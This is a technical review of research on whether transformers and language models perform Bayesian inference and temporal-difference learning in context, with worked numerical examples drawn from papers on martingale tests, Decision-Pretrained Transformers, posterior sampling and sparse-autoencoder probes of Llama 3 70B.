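A document usually keeps to one subject and format. A short biography, for instance, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) call whatever governs such a document its latent concept ("latent" because the text never states it). To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far. Some concepts are more common than others in the training text, so pretraining gives the model a prior over concepts.

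Their example is a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". The examples fit biographical text better than most other kinds, so "Polish" becomes a likely next word. For a finite list of concepts c, the prediction is

p(output | prompt) = Σ_c p(output | c, prompt) · p(c | prompt)

The model averages the predictions implied by each concept, giving more weight to concepts that the prompt makes more probable. Statisticians call the result the posterior predictive distribution.

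Suppose there are only two concepts, A and B. A governs 90% of the training documents and B governs 10%, but each example in the prompt is four times as likely under B as under A. The probability of "Polish" is 0.8 under B and 0.1 under A.

| Examples in the prompt | Probability of B | "Polish", averaging over concepts | "Polish", using only the likeliest concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
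| 1 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The last column follows a variant from *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023), in which the model selects one concept instead of averaging over several. Its predictions then change abruptly when a different concept becomes the most probable. Forecasting when a model's behavior will switch therefore requires knowing whether it selects or averages.

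Prompts contain jumps that ordinary text doesn't, though. A real biography wouldn't go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the model can still infer the concept if each example contains enough evidence about it to outweigh the error that the jumps introduce. The odds against every wrong concept then grow exponentially with the number of examples, and the model's top answer becomes the best one possible. Longer examples help because the inputs, as well as the answers, provide evidence about the concept. The proof assumes that the model reproduces the training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept was among those in training.

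They then trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of examples in the prompt. When all the training text came from a single concept, adding examples didn't help. The networks also failed on prompts from new concepts. The account predicts this failure, because no evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis that the prior rules out.

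Other results fit the Bayesian account less well. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10–40%. Bayesian inference on this kind of text could depend somewhat on order, since the end of one example affects how likely the next one is, but the theory doesn't predict an effect this large. A 12-layer transformer also got only 81% of answers right, while an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) got 96%, even though the two predicted ordinary training text about equally well. If in-context learning came only from fitting the training distribution, they should have scored about the same. Prompts are such improbable text that a model's training loss is a poor guide to how it will handle them.

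### Why training favors Bayesian predictions

A simpler argument uses coin tosses. Suppose a network trains on sequences of tosses, each from a different coin, with every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally common. Among training sequences that begin with 3 heads in 4 tosses, the next toss is heads two-thirds of the time. A network that minimizes its average error therefore has to predict a 2/3 chance of heads. Bayes' rule with a uniform prior gives the same answer, through the formula (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2).

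Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, develop this argument for regression. Their training process picks a type of task, then a function of that type, then noisy examples of the function. The predictor with the lowest expected squared error is the posterior mean, which averages the answers of all the functions that could have produced the examples, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The expected error of any other predictor splits into two parts:

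expected error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap is the average squared distance between the network's prediction and the posterior mean. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains even for an ideal learner.

After 3 heads in 4 tosses, the Bayesian estimate of a coin's chance of heads is 0.667, and the lowest possible expected squared error is the posterior variance, 0.032. A network that answers 0.70 has a Bayes gap of only 0.001, so its expected squared error is within 4% of that minimum. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model follows Bayes' rule closely.

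Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the gap shrinks as the network trains on more and longer prompts. They also show that an ideal learner identifies the type of task exponentially fast as examples accumulate. If the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs, their upper bound on the gap grows in proportion to the distance between the two distributions. The proof is for a transformer with uniform attention, which gives every example the same weight and so can't respond to their order. The "provably Bayesian" in the title therefore applies only to this kind of network trained on this kind of task, not to GPT-4.

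The Bayesian account is compatible with gradient descent and the other regression procedures. Ridge regression, which transformers match when the examples are noisy, gives the posterior mean if the regression weights and the noise are normally distributed and the penalty is set correctly. A network could compute that mean by gradient steps, Newton's method or another method.

### The martingale property

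It is hard to check whether a language model follows Bayes' rule, because nobody knows its prior. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, get around this with a requirement that holds for any prior. The martingale property says that a learner's expected future belief, by its own predictions, must equal its present belief. ("Belief" here means only the probability that a model assigns to something.)

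After 3 heads in 4 tosses, a learner with a uniform prior puts the chance of heads at 2/3. If the next toss is heads, the estimate rises to 5/7. If it is tails, the estimate falls to 4/7. The learner expects heads with probability 2/3, so its expected next estimate is

(2/3)(5/7) + (1/3)(4/7) = 14/21 = 2/3

If this average had been 0.73, the learner would have had reason to raise its estimate before seeing the toss. Such a violation means that a language model can shift its predictions in a consistent direction just by generating and reading imaginary data. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination".

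The expectation has to use the learner's own probabilities. If the coin is fair, the next estimate will average 9/14, or about 0.64, so an observer who knows the coin is fair can expect the estimate to fall. An agent whose behavior drifts in a foreseeable direction may still be perfectly Bayesian but have a prior that doesn't suit its situation.

Falck and colleagues test a version of the property that also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the data carries no information. Tosses of one coin are exchangeable, but daily sales with a weekly pattern are not, so a Bayesian forecaster should expect Saturday's sales to differ from Monday's.

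Passing the test doesn't prove Bayesian inference either. A learner that always moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward the latest outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, also passes. From 2/3, it moves to 0.7 after heads or 0.6 after tails, and these average 2/3 when weighted by its own probabilities. But starting from 0.5, it ends at 0.495 after heads then tails, and at 0.505 after tails then heads. A Bayesian who believed the tosses were exchangeable would reach the same estimate in either order.

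### Language models on simple data

Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. In the coin experiment, they showed a model 50 tosses of a coin whose chance of heads was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and had it continue the list many times. They checked whether the average toss stayed the same along the continuations, and whether later changes were correlated with earlier tosses. They ran a Bayesian model with a uniform prior through the same procedure to get a 95% range for each measure.

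On continuations of 25 tosses, most models stayed within the range most of the time. The main exception was GPT-4 when the chance of heads was 0.3 or 0.5. On continuations of 100 tosses, models left the range more often.

The models did worse on other data. The researchers drew 100 numbers from a bell curve centered on −1 and had models generate 50 more. Every model tested on this except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian reference in other settings. The researchers also made up medical records in which 70% of patients with a symptom had a disease and 30% of those without it did. After reading 80 records and generating 40, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated from the reference.

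Another test measured how the models' uncertainty changed with more data. For a Bayesian learner, four times as much data should roughly halve the spread of plausible estimates. The spread shrank more slowly in Llama-2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen few coin tosses. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate. Falck and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have done worse than the larger GPT-3 on coin tosses because OpenAI had trained them further to follow instructions.

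The paper concludes that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian. They do rule out exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable data, but it is less clear how much the long continuations count against an approximate version, because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, it will do so in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones. Falck and colleagues raise this problem and therefore put more weight on the shorter continuations. Also, many lists in ordinary text have patterns, so a Bayesian model might reasonably assign some probability to a pattern in a list of zeros and ones, and it then wouldn't treat the data as exchangeable.

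Even so, the failures matter for anyone who uses a model this way. Falck and colleagues imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to predict the rest, to help decide whether to stop early. If the model violates exchangeability, its forecast can depend on the order in which it fills in the missing results.

### Training a language model to be more Bayesian

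All of those models are several generations old. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) looks at what further training can do. In its task, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user in each of five rounds. The user has fixed preferences about price, duration, departure time and number of stops. After each recommendation, the assistant learns which flight the user preferred and can use this to improve the next one.

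They compared three versions of Gemma-2 9B, an open model from Google, that Qiu and colleagues had prepared. The first was the original model. The second had been trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, including the wrong guesses it makes while still uncertain. The third had been trained on the user's true choices. The original matched the ideal assistant's recommendations at close to the chance rate of one in three. The model trained on true choices matched them 69% of the time, and the one trained on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations 84%.

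Shuffling the earlier rounds did not significantly change either fine-tuned model's accuracy, which is what Bayes' rule requires in this task. The Bayes-trained model also made more sensible mistakes. When it was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the ideal assistant's second choice and 17% to the assistant's last choice, compared with 48% and 26% for the other fine-tuned model.

Linear probes could recover estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both fine-tuned models, more accurately in the Bayes-trained one. A model may not use the information a probe can recover, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also inserted a different prior about the user into the Bayes-trained model. This changed its recommendations, though no single layer or token accounted for the whole effect. When they transferred its internal beliefs to the model trained on true choices, that model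 became more accurate but remained less accurate than the Bayes-trained one. The Bayes-trained model seems to have better beliefs and to use them better.

This is evidence that a language model can learn to use something like a posterior, but that ordinary training doesn't produce one automatically, at least with limited data. In principle, a model trained on enough true choices should learn how probable each choice is, just as the coin network learns to answer 2/3. But a single true choice is a noisy training signal, because the model often couldn't have predicted it. An ideal assistant's recommendation is less noisy because it reflects only the evidence available at the time.

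### Acting on a posterior

An agent that learns from reward has to turn its beliefs into choices. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, does this for bandit problems by drawing a success rate for each option from the posterior and picking the option with the highest draw.

Suppose an agent starts with uniform priors, and one option has 3 wins and 1 loss while another is untried. Their posterior mean success rates are 2/3 and 1/2. A greedy rule picks the option with the higher mean, so here it never picks the untried one. Thompson sampling picks the untried one a third of the time, because a uniform draw for it beats a draw of p for the familiar option with probability 1 − p, which averages 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

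Under the agent's beliefs, the probability that the untried option is better is also 1/3. In general, Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that it is the best, so it explores when it is uncertain and explores less as evidence comes in. If the agent tries the new option, the probability of choosing it again rises to 11/21 after a win and falls to 1/7 after a loss. The agent considers a win and a loss equally likely, and the average of the two probabilities is 1/3, so the martingale property applies to its choice probabilities as well as its estimates.

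### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which should, in theory, update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and act by posterior sampling. For each training case, they created a bandit with five options, each with a random average reward, and generated a history of up to 500 choices and rewards. They knew which option was best because they had created the bandit, and they trained the network to predict that option from the history and from every shorter version of it.

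When deployed, DPT starts with an empty history. It samples an action from its predicted probabilities, adds the action and its reward to the history, and repeats.

Ideal training would produce Thompson sampling, even though this training has no explicit exploration objective. If the priors are uniform, the untried option is best in a third of the training cases with the history above, 3 wins and 1 loss on one option and nothing on the other. The network minimizes its training loss by giving the untried option a probability of 1/3, and sampling from that prediction picks it a third of the time. The exploration comes entirely from the sampling, so a DPT that always took its most probable action would pick the familiar option here every time, like the greedy rule.

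Lee and colleagues prove the equivalence assuming that the network's predictions match the training distribution exactly and that the actions in the training histories depend only on what the history shows. If an expert who already knew the best option had chosen some of the actions, the frequency of an option would itself be evidence that it was good. For tasks with changing states, the proof applies to a modified DPT that also reads its earlier choices within the episode.

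On 200 new bandits, DPT performed as well as Thompson sampling and UCB, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to options it has tried less. When the options' rewards shared a hidden linear structure, DPT learned to exploit it, even though its training histories came from a version of Thompson sampling that ignored the structure. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) later showed that the same kind of training works when the history contains only comparisons between actions instead of rewards.

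The amount of training needed is a separate question. Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, addressed it for linear bandits, in which each option's average reward is a weighted sum of its known features. They measure regret, the total reward that an agent loses by not always choosing the best option. Up to a constant factor, the expected regret of a DPT-style transformer over T rounds is at most

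d√T · log(Td) + √R · T² · √(log(N·T/δ) / n)

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of training histories, N measures how flexible the network is, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and R measures how much Thompson sampling's choices would have differed from those of the policy that produced the training histories. The first term is the regret of Thompson sampling, which grows much more slowly than T, so the average regret per round shrinks. The second term is the extra regret from imperfect imitation, which shrinks as n grows.

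To support this bound, Lin and colleagues construct transformer weights that approximate Thompson sampling, using simplified attention and a number of layers that grows roughly with √T. They also assume that training finds the best-fitting weights available. Keeping the bound's second term to the order of √T takes at least T³ training histories, or 125 million for 500 rounds, and R can itself grow exponentially with T. Real networks may need far fewer histories, since this is a worst-case limit with an unspecified constant, but the theory doesn't guarantee that a network with an ordinary amount of training will approximate Thompson sampling closely.

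### Two conditions for posterior sampling

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, tested trained networks directly. They count a transformer as a posterior sampler if its probability of choosing action a after history D can be written as

π(a | D) = ∫ K(a | θ) p(θ | D) dθ

where θ stands for the unknown facts about the task, p(θ | D) is a posterior from some prior, and K(a | θ) is the probability of choosing a if θ were known. In Thompson sampling, K puts all its weight on the best action. The definition is only about behavior, so the network doesn't have to store a posterior anywhere.

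Any such sampler must satisfy the martingale property. If it also treats rewards as coming from a fixed distribution of a standard type, its behavior must depend only on a *sufficient statistic*, a summary of the history that keeps everything relevant to the posterior. For an ordinary bandit with win-or-lose rewards, this summary is the number of times the agent has chosen each option and the total reward from each.

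The summary would be very useful to an evaluator. A Bayesian agent that assumed a constant success rate would treat all histories with the same number of passes alike, so the more than one billion possible histories of 30 pass-or-fail attempts would reduce to 31 cases.

To test this, Chen and colleagues changed histories in ways that preserve the sufficient statistic. *Sorting* puts the action-reward pairs in order of increasing reward. *Reward replacement* changes the individual rewards but keeps each option's total, so rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 might become 0.4 and 0.6. They applied these changes to histories from 5,000 random environments and tested whether the network's action probabilities changed on average. Replacement isn't possible when rewards are only 0 or 1, so they used only sorting for those bandits.

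The martingale test requires reward predictions, which DPT doesn't make, so the researchers trained two variants that do. DPT′ predicts the best option and its reward, and GDPT predicts the next action and reward in histories generated by Thompson sampling. Each variant generated 5,000 continuations of a fixed starting history, and the researchers compared the average action probabilities at the end with those at the start. All the networks were small, with four layers, and were trained on 80,000 environments, or 800,000 for linear bandits.

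| Network | Sorting and replacement | Martingale property |
|---|---|---|
| DPT | Failed every test | Not testable |
| DPT′ | Failed every test | Failed every test |
| GDPT | Failed every test | Failed all but two tests |

Both exceptions were among the 15 tests on win-or-lose (Bernoulli) bandits that started from a history GDPT had collected itself. Their p-values were 0.099 and 0.094, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the network satisfied the condition being tested.) The network failed the other 13 tests, several of them narrowly. After a standard correction for running 15 tests, 8 of those failures would remain, including all 6 from tests that started with histories of at least 200 rounds.

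Sensitivity to order was not the main problem. A standard transformer can attach meaning to where an item appears, so Chen and colleagues rebuilt DPT and DPT′ for bandits with bell-curve rewards to make order irrelevant. They removed the position information, let every position attend to every other, and averaged over positions at the end. Sorting then had no effect, as the design guaranteed, but both networks still failed every replacement test, and DPT′ still failed every martingale test.

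The way DPT′ is trained could also explain its martingale failures. It learns the reward of the *best* option, and an option pays more on average when it turns out to be best. In the example above, the untried option wins half the time overall but 79% of the time when it is the better of the two. A perfectly trained DPT′ would therefore generate rewards that are too high on average. After one imagined round, its probability of choosing the untried option would rise from 0.33 to about 0.37 on average, which violates the martingale property even though each of its action probabilities was correct. Chen and colleagues treat these continuations as the network's posterior predictions, but the training they describe doesn't seem to produce such predictions. GDPT avoids the problem because it learns from the rewards that followed each choice, so its failures are better evidence.

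The altered histories are also unlike anything the networks would normally have seen in training. Rewards rarely climb steadily for 500 rounds, and the replacement noise was more spread out than the real noise. An exact posterior sampler would handle these histories correctly, but a network could fail on them and still closely approximate posterior sampling on ordinary histories.

### Good performance and small p-values

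In bandits with bell-curve rewards, GDPT's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling, even though GDPT failed the tests there. An agent's regret can show how well it learns but can't identify its algorithm, because many different policies earn similar rewards. DPT performed as well as both UCB and Thompson sampling in Lee and colleagues' experiments, yet UCB makes no random draws from a posterior. If two options pay off 60% and 59% of the time, an agent can choose between them in any proportion and lose at most 0.01 per round on average.

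Many of the p-values are below 10⁻³⁰⁰, which means that chance almost certainly can't explain the deviation, but the deviation could still be small. Suppose sorting changed the probability of an action by one percentage point on average, with a standard deviation of two points across environments. With 5,000 environments, the p-value would be below 10⁻²⁷⁰. Even an average change of a tenth of a point would give a p-value of about 0.0004. The tests can also miss large effects, because they measure only the average change. If sorting raised a probability by 20 points in half the environments and lowered it by 20 points in the rest, the average change would be zero.

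Total variation distance is a better measure of how much a network's choices differ from Thompson sampling. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If Thompson sampling would choose two options with probabilities 0.67 and 0.33, and a network chooses them with probabilities 0.70 and 0.30, the distance is 0.03. Chen and colleagues graph this distance for their networks but don't state its size in the text. For DPT′ and GDPT on preset histories with bell-curve rewards, they report that it remains positive even though performance is close. The size matters to an evaluator who wants to use Thompson sampling to predict an agent's choices, because an error of one percentage point would hardly affect the predictions but an error of 20 points would make them unreliable.

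## Do transformers learn from reward by temporal difference errors?

Small transformers can run temporal difference (TD) learning in a forward pass, and some have learned to do so from training on random value-estimation tasks. For language models, the best evidence comes from Meta's Llama 3 70B. It has internal features that track TD errors, and switching them off makes it worse at learning from rewards in its prompt. TD learning is therefore a serious candidate for how language models learn from reward, but these features could instead carry a more general signal that something unexpected has happened.

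### The error and the update

After every step, an agent that uses TD learning calculates the TD error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the estimated value of the state the agent left, r is the reward, V(s′) is the estimated value of the new state, and γ is the discount. The agent then corrects its old estimate by a fraction α of the error, the learning rate:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Suppose a software agent makes an edit that doesn't fix any tests yet, so the reward is 0, but leaves the code in a state it values at 1. If the agent valued the earlier state at 0.5 and the discount is 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.5, the earlier state's value rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, even though the reward was 0.

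Repeated updates carry credit back to earlier choices. Say that state A always leads to state B with no reward, and B leads to the end of the task with a reward of 1. With the same discount and learning rate, and with both values starting at zero, the estimates change like this:

| Times through the task | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
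| Many | 0.9 | 1 |

The first time through, only B's value rises, because the agent was in B when it got the reward. The second time, A's value rises too, because A leads to B, which now has some value.

An agent that chooses actions can use Q-learning, a version of TD learning that estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. Its error is r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state s′.

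### Why TD is not gradient descent

The TD update looks like a gradient step on a squared error, but its target, r + γV(s′), contains another of the learner's own estimates. Gradient descent on ½δ² would change both estimates. In the example with the edit, it would raise the earlier value from 0.5 to 0.7 and lower the later value from 1 to 0.82, although the agent saw no evidence that the later state was worse than it thought. TD changes only the earlier value, which is why researchers call it a *semi-gradient* method.

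No other fixed loss would produce the TD updates either. If two updates come from the same loss, B's value must affect A's update exactly as much as A's value affects B's. In the chain above, the first effect is γ and the second is zero, because B's update doesn't use A's value. The constructions for gradient descent on a prompt's examples therefore don't automatically cover TD.

### TD in a forward pass

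Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, wrote down transformer weights that implement temporal difference learning. Their networks perform *policy evaluation*, which means that they estimate the value of one state from a record of the states and rewards of an agent with a fixed policy, and don't choose actions themselves.

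The estimate is linear, V(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of numbers describing the state. For the chain, φ(A) can be (1, 0) and φ(B) can be (0, 1), so w lists the two states' values. Each column of the prompt holds one transition as (φ(s), γφ(s′), r). The last column, the query, holds φ for the state to evaluate and zeros elsewhere.

The construction resembles the one that von Oswald and colleagues found for gradient descent. It uses linear attention, and each layer changes only the last slot of each column. If yᵢ is the number in that slot for transition i, the layer computes

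Δw = (1/n) C Σⱼ yⱼ φ(sⱼ)

yᵢ ← yᵢ + Δw · (γφ(s′ᵢ) − φ(sᵢ))

where n is the number of transitions and C is a matrix, fixed in the network's weights, that sets the step size. At the start, the slot holds the reward, which is the TD error when all values are zero. After each layer, it holds the TD error under the new *w*. The query has no next state, so its slot ends up holding −w · φ(s), and flipping the sign gives the estimated value.

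With the two transitions of the chain, A as the query, and C equal to the identity matrix, the slots change as follows:

| | A to B | B to end | Query | Estimated value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After one layer | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| After two layers | 0.45 | 0.25 | −0.225 | 0.225 |
| After three layers | 0.338 | 0.125 | −0.45 | 0.45 |

The estimates for A are the same as before. Each layer has the same effect as another trip through the task, even though the prompt contains only one. The number of layers also limits how far back value can spread from the reward. If every state has its own feature, as here, a network with three layers can't give any value to a state four steps away from the reward.

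Wang and colleagues ran a 15-layer network with weights of this form on 300 random tasks, and its average error fell as the context grew. They also found weights that implement several other algorithms, including the *residual gradient* method, which is true gradient descent on the squared TD error. Since linear attention can express both this method and TD learning, the construction alone gives no reason to expect one over the other.

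### What training finds

To see which one training would produce, Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer linear network on 4,000 random variations of Boyan's chain, a small standard test problem for reinforcement learning. Each variation had new transition probabilities, rewards and state features. They used TD to adjust the network's weights, but the training signal depended only on the network's value estimates, so it didn't force the layers themselves to run TD.

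Averaged over 30 training runs, the learned matrices closely matched the hand-written ones except in scale. Networks with two, three or four layers all learned the TD form rather than the residual gradient form. Wang and colleagues report the same overall conclusion for softmax attention and for tasks based on CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

In-context TD appeared only when the tasks varied enough. It didn't emerge when every task had the same transition probabilities or the same state features, perhaps because the network could then store much of what it needed in its weights.

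The theory is much weaker than the experiment. For a single layer, Wang and colleagues prove that a certain set of weights is invariant, meaning that if the weights are in the set, the average training update keeps them there. They don't prove that training reaches the set. A single layer is also an odd test of TD. All values start at zero, so the TD error is just the reward, and the layer's only step is identical to a gradient step toward predicting the immediate reward. The next state, which distinguishes TD from simpler methods, has no effect until the second layer.

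### From values to actions

*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) extends the construction to two algorithms that also improve the agent's choices. Like Q-learning, SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action) estimates action values, but its target uses the action the agent actually took next instead of the best one available. Actor-critic methods have two sets of parameters: a critic, which estimates state values and computes TD errors, and an actor, which makes an action more likely after a positive error and less likely after a negative one.

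In both constructions, one linear attention layer reads a short trajectory and the current parameters, then outputs updated parameters. A program outside the network uses the updated parameters to choose the next actions, records what happens, and feeds the new trajectory back to the network. A language model agent has no such parameters in its prompt, so it would have to use the history to rebuild whatever it has learned.

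The training target was the exact SARSA or actor-critic update for each trajectory. Success therefore shows that training can find the right weights when the targets come from the algorithm itself. Wang and colleagues did not train their network on such targets, so it is better evidence that TD can emerge without them.

Liang and Lai do prove a convergence result, which they believe is the first for in-context reinforcement learning. If the weights start close enough to a correct solution, training drives the loss toward zero exponentially fast and the weights settle on a correct solution. The proof treats training as a continuous process with infinitely small steps, and it makes five assumptions about the training data:

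- The features, rewards and parameters stay within fixed bounds.
- The current parameters vary in every direction.
- The trajectories vary enough to expose an error in any part of the attention scores.
- The TD errors, combined with the states and rewards, vary enough to expose an error in any part of the value matrix.
- Errors in these two parts of the network don't cancel each other out.

The first two are easy to guarantee by design. Liang and Lai argue that the others usually hold when features and rewards are random and the agent explores, and they checked this numerically for their own tasks.

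In the experiments, the blocks of weights that the algorithm doesn't need were set to zero, and the others started at small random values. After training on 5,000 random tasks with nine states and four actions, the learned weights had a cosine similarity of 1.000 with the hand-written ones. On 100 new tasks, the networks' rewards closely tracked those of the real algorithms. The SARSA network also found the shortest safe path in a cliff-walking task unlike anything in its training.

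The result depends on the form of attention. Neither a single softmax head nor a single head using ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, could match the real algorithm. Two ReLU heads could, which makes sense because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, so together they can reproduce linear attention. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) argues that softmax transformers can also implement in-context reinforcement learning. The actor-critic network also relied on a precomputed term in its prompt that indicated how to make each action more likely. When Liang and Lai replaced this term with raw features, the network no longer recovered the exact actor update.

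A transformer trained on a different target can learn a very different algorithm. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a three-layer transformer on small mazes to predict the best action, as in the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. In new 5 × 5 grids, it performed almost perfectly after encountering the reward once, and did better than Q-learning trained to convergence on the same experience. It also took shortcuts in more than 60% of tests, often through places it had never visited, compared with 2% for random choices.

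In tree-shaped mazes, Q-learning struggled when it started from a state that the agent had visited only after its last reward. No recorded path led from that state to the reward, so Q-learning could not pass the reward's value back to it. The transformer did better, apparently because it had learned how to reverse a move. It stored intermediate results at the positions of past steps and retrieved them when it had to choose a move. Fang and Rajan conclude that it used neither a standard value-learning method such as TD nor standard planning with a map.

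### Looking for TD errors in Llama

None of these networks was trained on text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) looked for TD errors in Llama 3 70B, a language model not trained specifically to run a reinforcement learning algorithm in context.

Their main experiment was a game with two choices per episode. The first choice, left or right, led to an apple or an orange and earned no points. The second, also left or right, earned points and ended the episode. The outcomes were deterministic. To play well, Llama had to credit the first choice for points that came only after the second. It played 100 runs of 30 episodes, with random choices in the first 7 episodes so that it saw a range of outcomes. Llama did significantly better than chance and often found the best pair of choices, while the smaller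 8B version performed roughly at chance.

Demircan and colleagues then fitted simple models to Llama's choices and measured the fit by negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. Q-learning scored 2,729, a myopic version that counted only immediate rewards scored 2,864, and a model that repeated earlier choices scored 5,745. Q-learning's advantage over the myopic version was statistically significant (p = 0.001) but not large. If the scores cover the 4,600 choices that Llama made itself, a coin toss would score about 3,188. On that assumption, the typical probability given to each choice was 55% for Q-learning and 54% for the myopic version.

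The repetition model was a weak alternative to Q-learning. Its tendency to repeat was adjustable, so with that tendency set to zero it could always have fit as well as a coin toss. A reviewer suggested a stronger alternative, a model that favored whatever Llama had done in the most rewarding episode so far. Q-learning also fit better than this model.

### Sparse autoencoders

To look inside the model, Demircan and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Llama's residual stream holds 8,192 numbers at each token, and a single number rarely corresponds to a single concept, because the network spreads concepts over many numbers and reuses each number for many concepts. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite such a vector as a combination of a few active units, called latents. Its training minimizes

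‖h − h̃‖² + β‖z‖₁²

where h is the original vector, h̃ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and z is the list of the latents' activities. The first term favors an accurate copy. The second penalizes activity, so that the SAE uses only a few latents for each vector. Researchers often find these easier to interpret than the original numbers.

They trained a separate SAE for each of Llama's 80 layers. The training data included versions of the game in which the points or the outcomes of the first choice changed partway through, because sudden changes produce large TD errors. They then ran a Q-learning model on the same experiences and compared its TD errors with the activations of every SAE latent.

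The latent that best matched the TD error was in block 34, with a correlation of 0.58. Both signals jumped when the game changed. On its own, this would be modest evidence, because the signals share about a third of their variance, the correlation is the highest of many, and Demircan and colleagues averaged the TD error over the last four transitions partly because that fit Llama's representations well.

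In the more important test, an intervention, the researchers replaced the residual stream in block 34 with the SAE's reconstruction before each choice and set the TD latent to zero. Llama's scores fell significantly, and its choices became less like those of Q-learning. When they instead zeroed the latent that correlated least with the TD error in the same block, the choices didn't become less like those of Q-learning.

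In another test, they multiplied the TD latent by −10 (the 2024 preprint describes this as clamping). Correlations with Q-values and TD errors in later blocks dropped substantially. This test is hard to interpret because a latent in this kind of SAE is never negative in normal operation. Forcing it below zero puts the network into an unfamiliar state, so the lower correlations could partly reflect general damage.

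### Predicting another learner, and learning without reward

In a second task, Llama read the record of a Q-learning agent navigating to a goal in a 5 × 5 grid and had to predict the agent's next move. The agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 point for every other step. Llama's predictions improved over time and were better when the record contained the true rewards rather than random ones. Switching off four latents that each had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the agent's TD errors significantly reduced Llama's accuracy, while switching off control latents had very little effect.

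A rule that copies the most rewarding episode would make nearly the same predictions as Llama in this grid. To separate the two, Demircan and colleagues used a 7 × 7 grid with a random starting point in each episode. Llama still learned to predict the agent, while the copying rule stayed around chance, which is good evidence against simple copying. However, the TD errors in this task belonged to the agent Llama was predicting, and representing another learner's errors to predict it is different from learning from one's own rewards.

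A third task had no rewards. Llama read a list of 401 words produced by a random walk on a hidden graph of 15 words, which formed three clusters and had four neighbors each. It predicted the next word correctly 24.3% of the time, and the best possible score was 25%.

TD can learn the structure of such a graph by estimating a *successor representation*, a table of how often the walk is expected to visit each word in the future, with later visits counting for less. Demircan and colleagues compared this with simply counting which word follows which. Llama's latents had a correlation of 0.62 with the successor representation and 0.49 with the table of counts. The gap was much larger for the error signals, with correlations of 0.60 for TD errors and 0.18 for the counting model's surprise, which is based on the probability it had assigned to the next word.

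Switching off one temporal difference (TD) latent in block 64 cut Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9% and distorted the clusters in the next block. Signals resembling TD errors soon reappeared in later blocks, so the latent was probably not the only source of that information.

### TD error or general surprise?

These results show that Llama contains signals resembling TD errors and that its behavior depends on them, but they don't establish that it runs the whole algorithm. In TD learning, the error raises or lowers the value of the preceding state or action by an amount proportional to the error. A signal that only marked unexpected events, so that later layers attended to them, could also correlate with TD errors and impair learning when removed.

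The graph task supports both readings. The TD error matched the latents far better than one natural measure of surprise did, which counts against the simplest alternative. But the signal appeared without any reward, so it may belong to a general system for predicting what comes next that is also used to learn from reward. In the grid task, swapping the plus and minus signs of the rewards affected Llama's predictions less than removing the rewards did. Llama may have used the goal as a landmark whatever its sign, because it was still the only place with a different reward. A TD learner that maximized the swapped rewards would have learned to avoid the goal.

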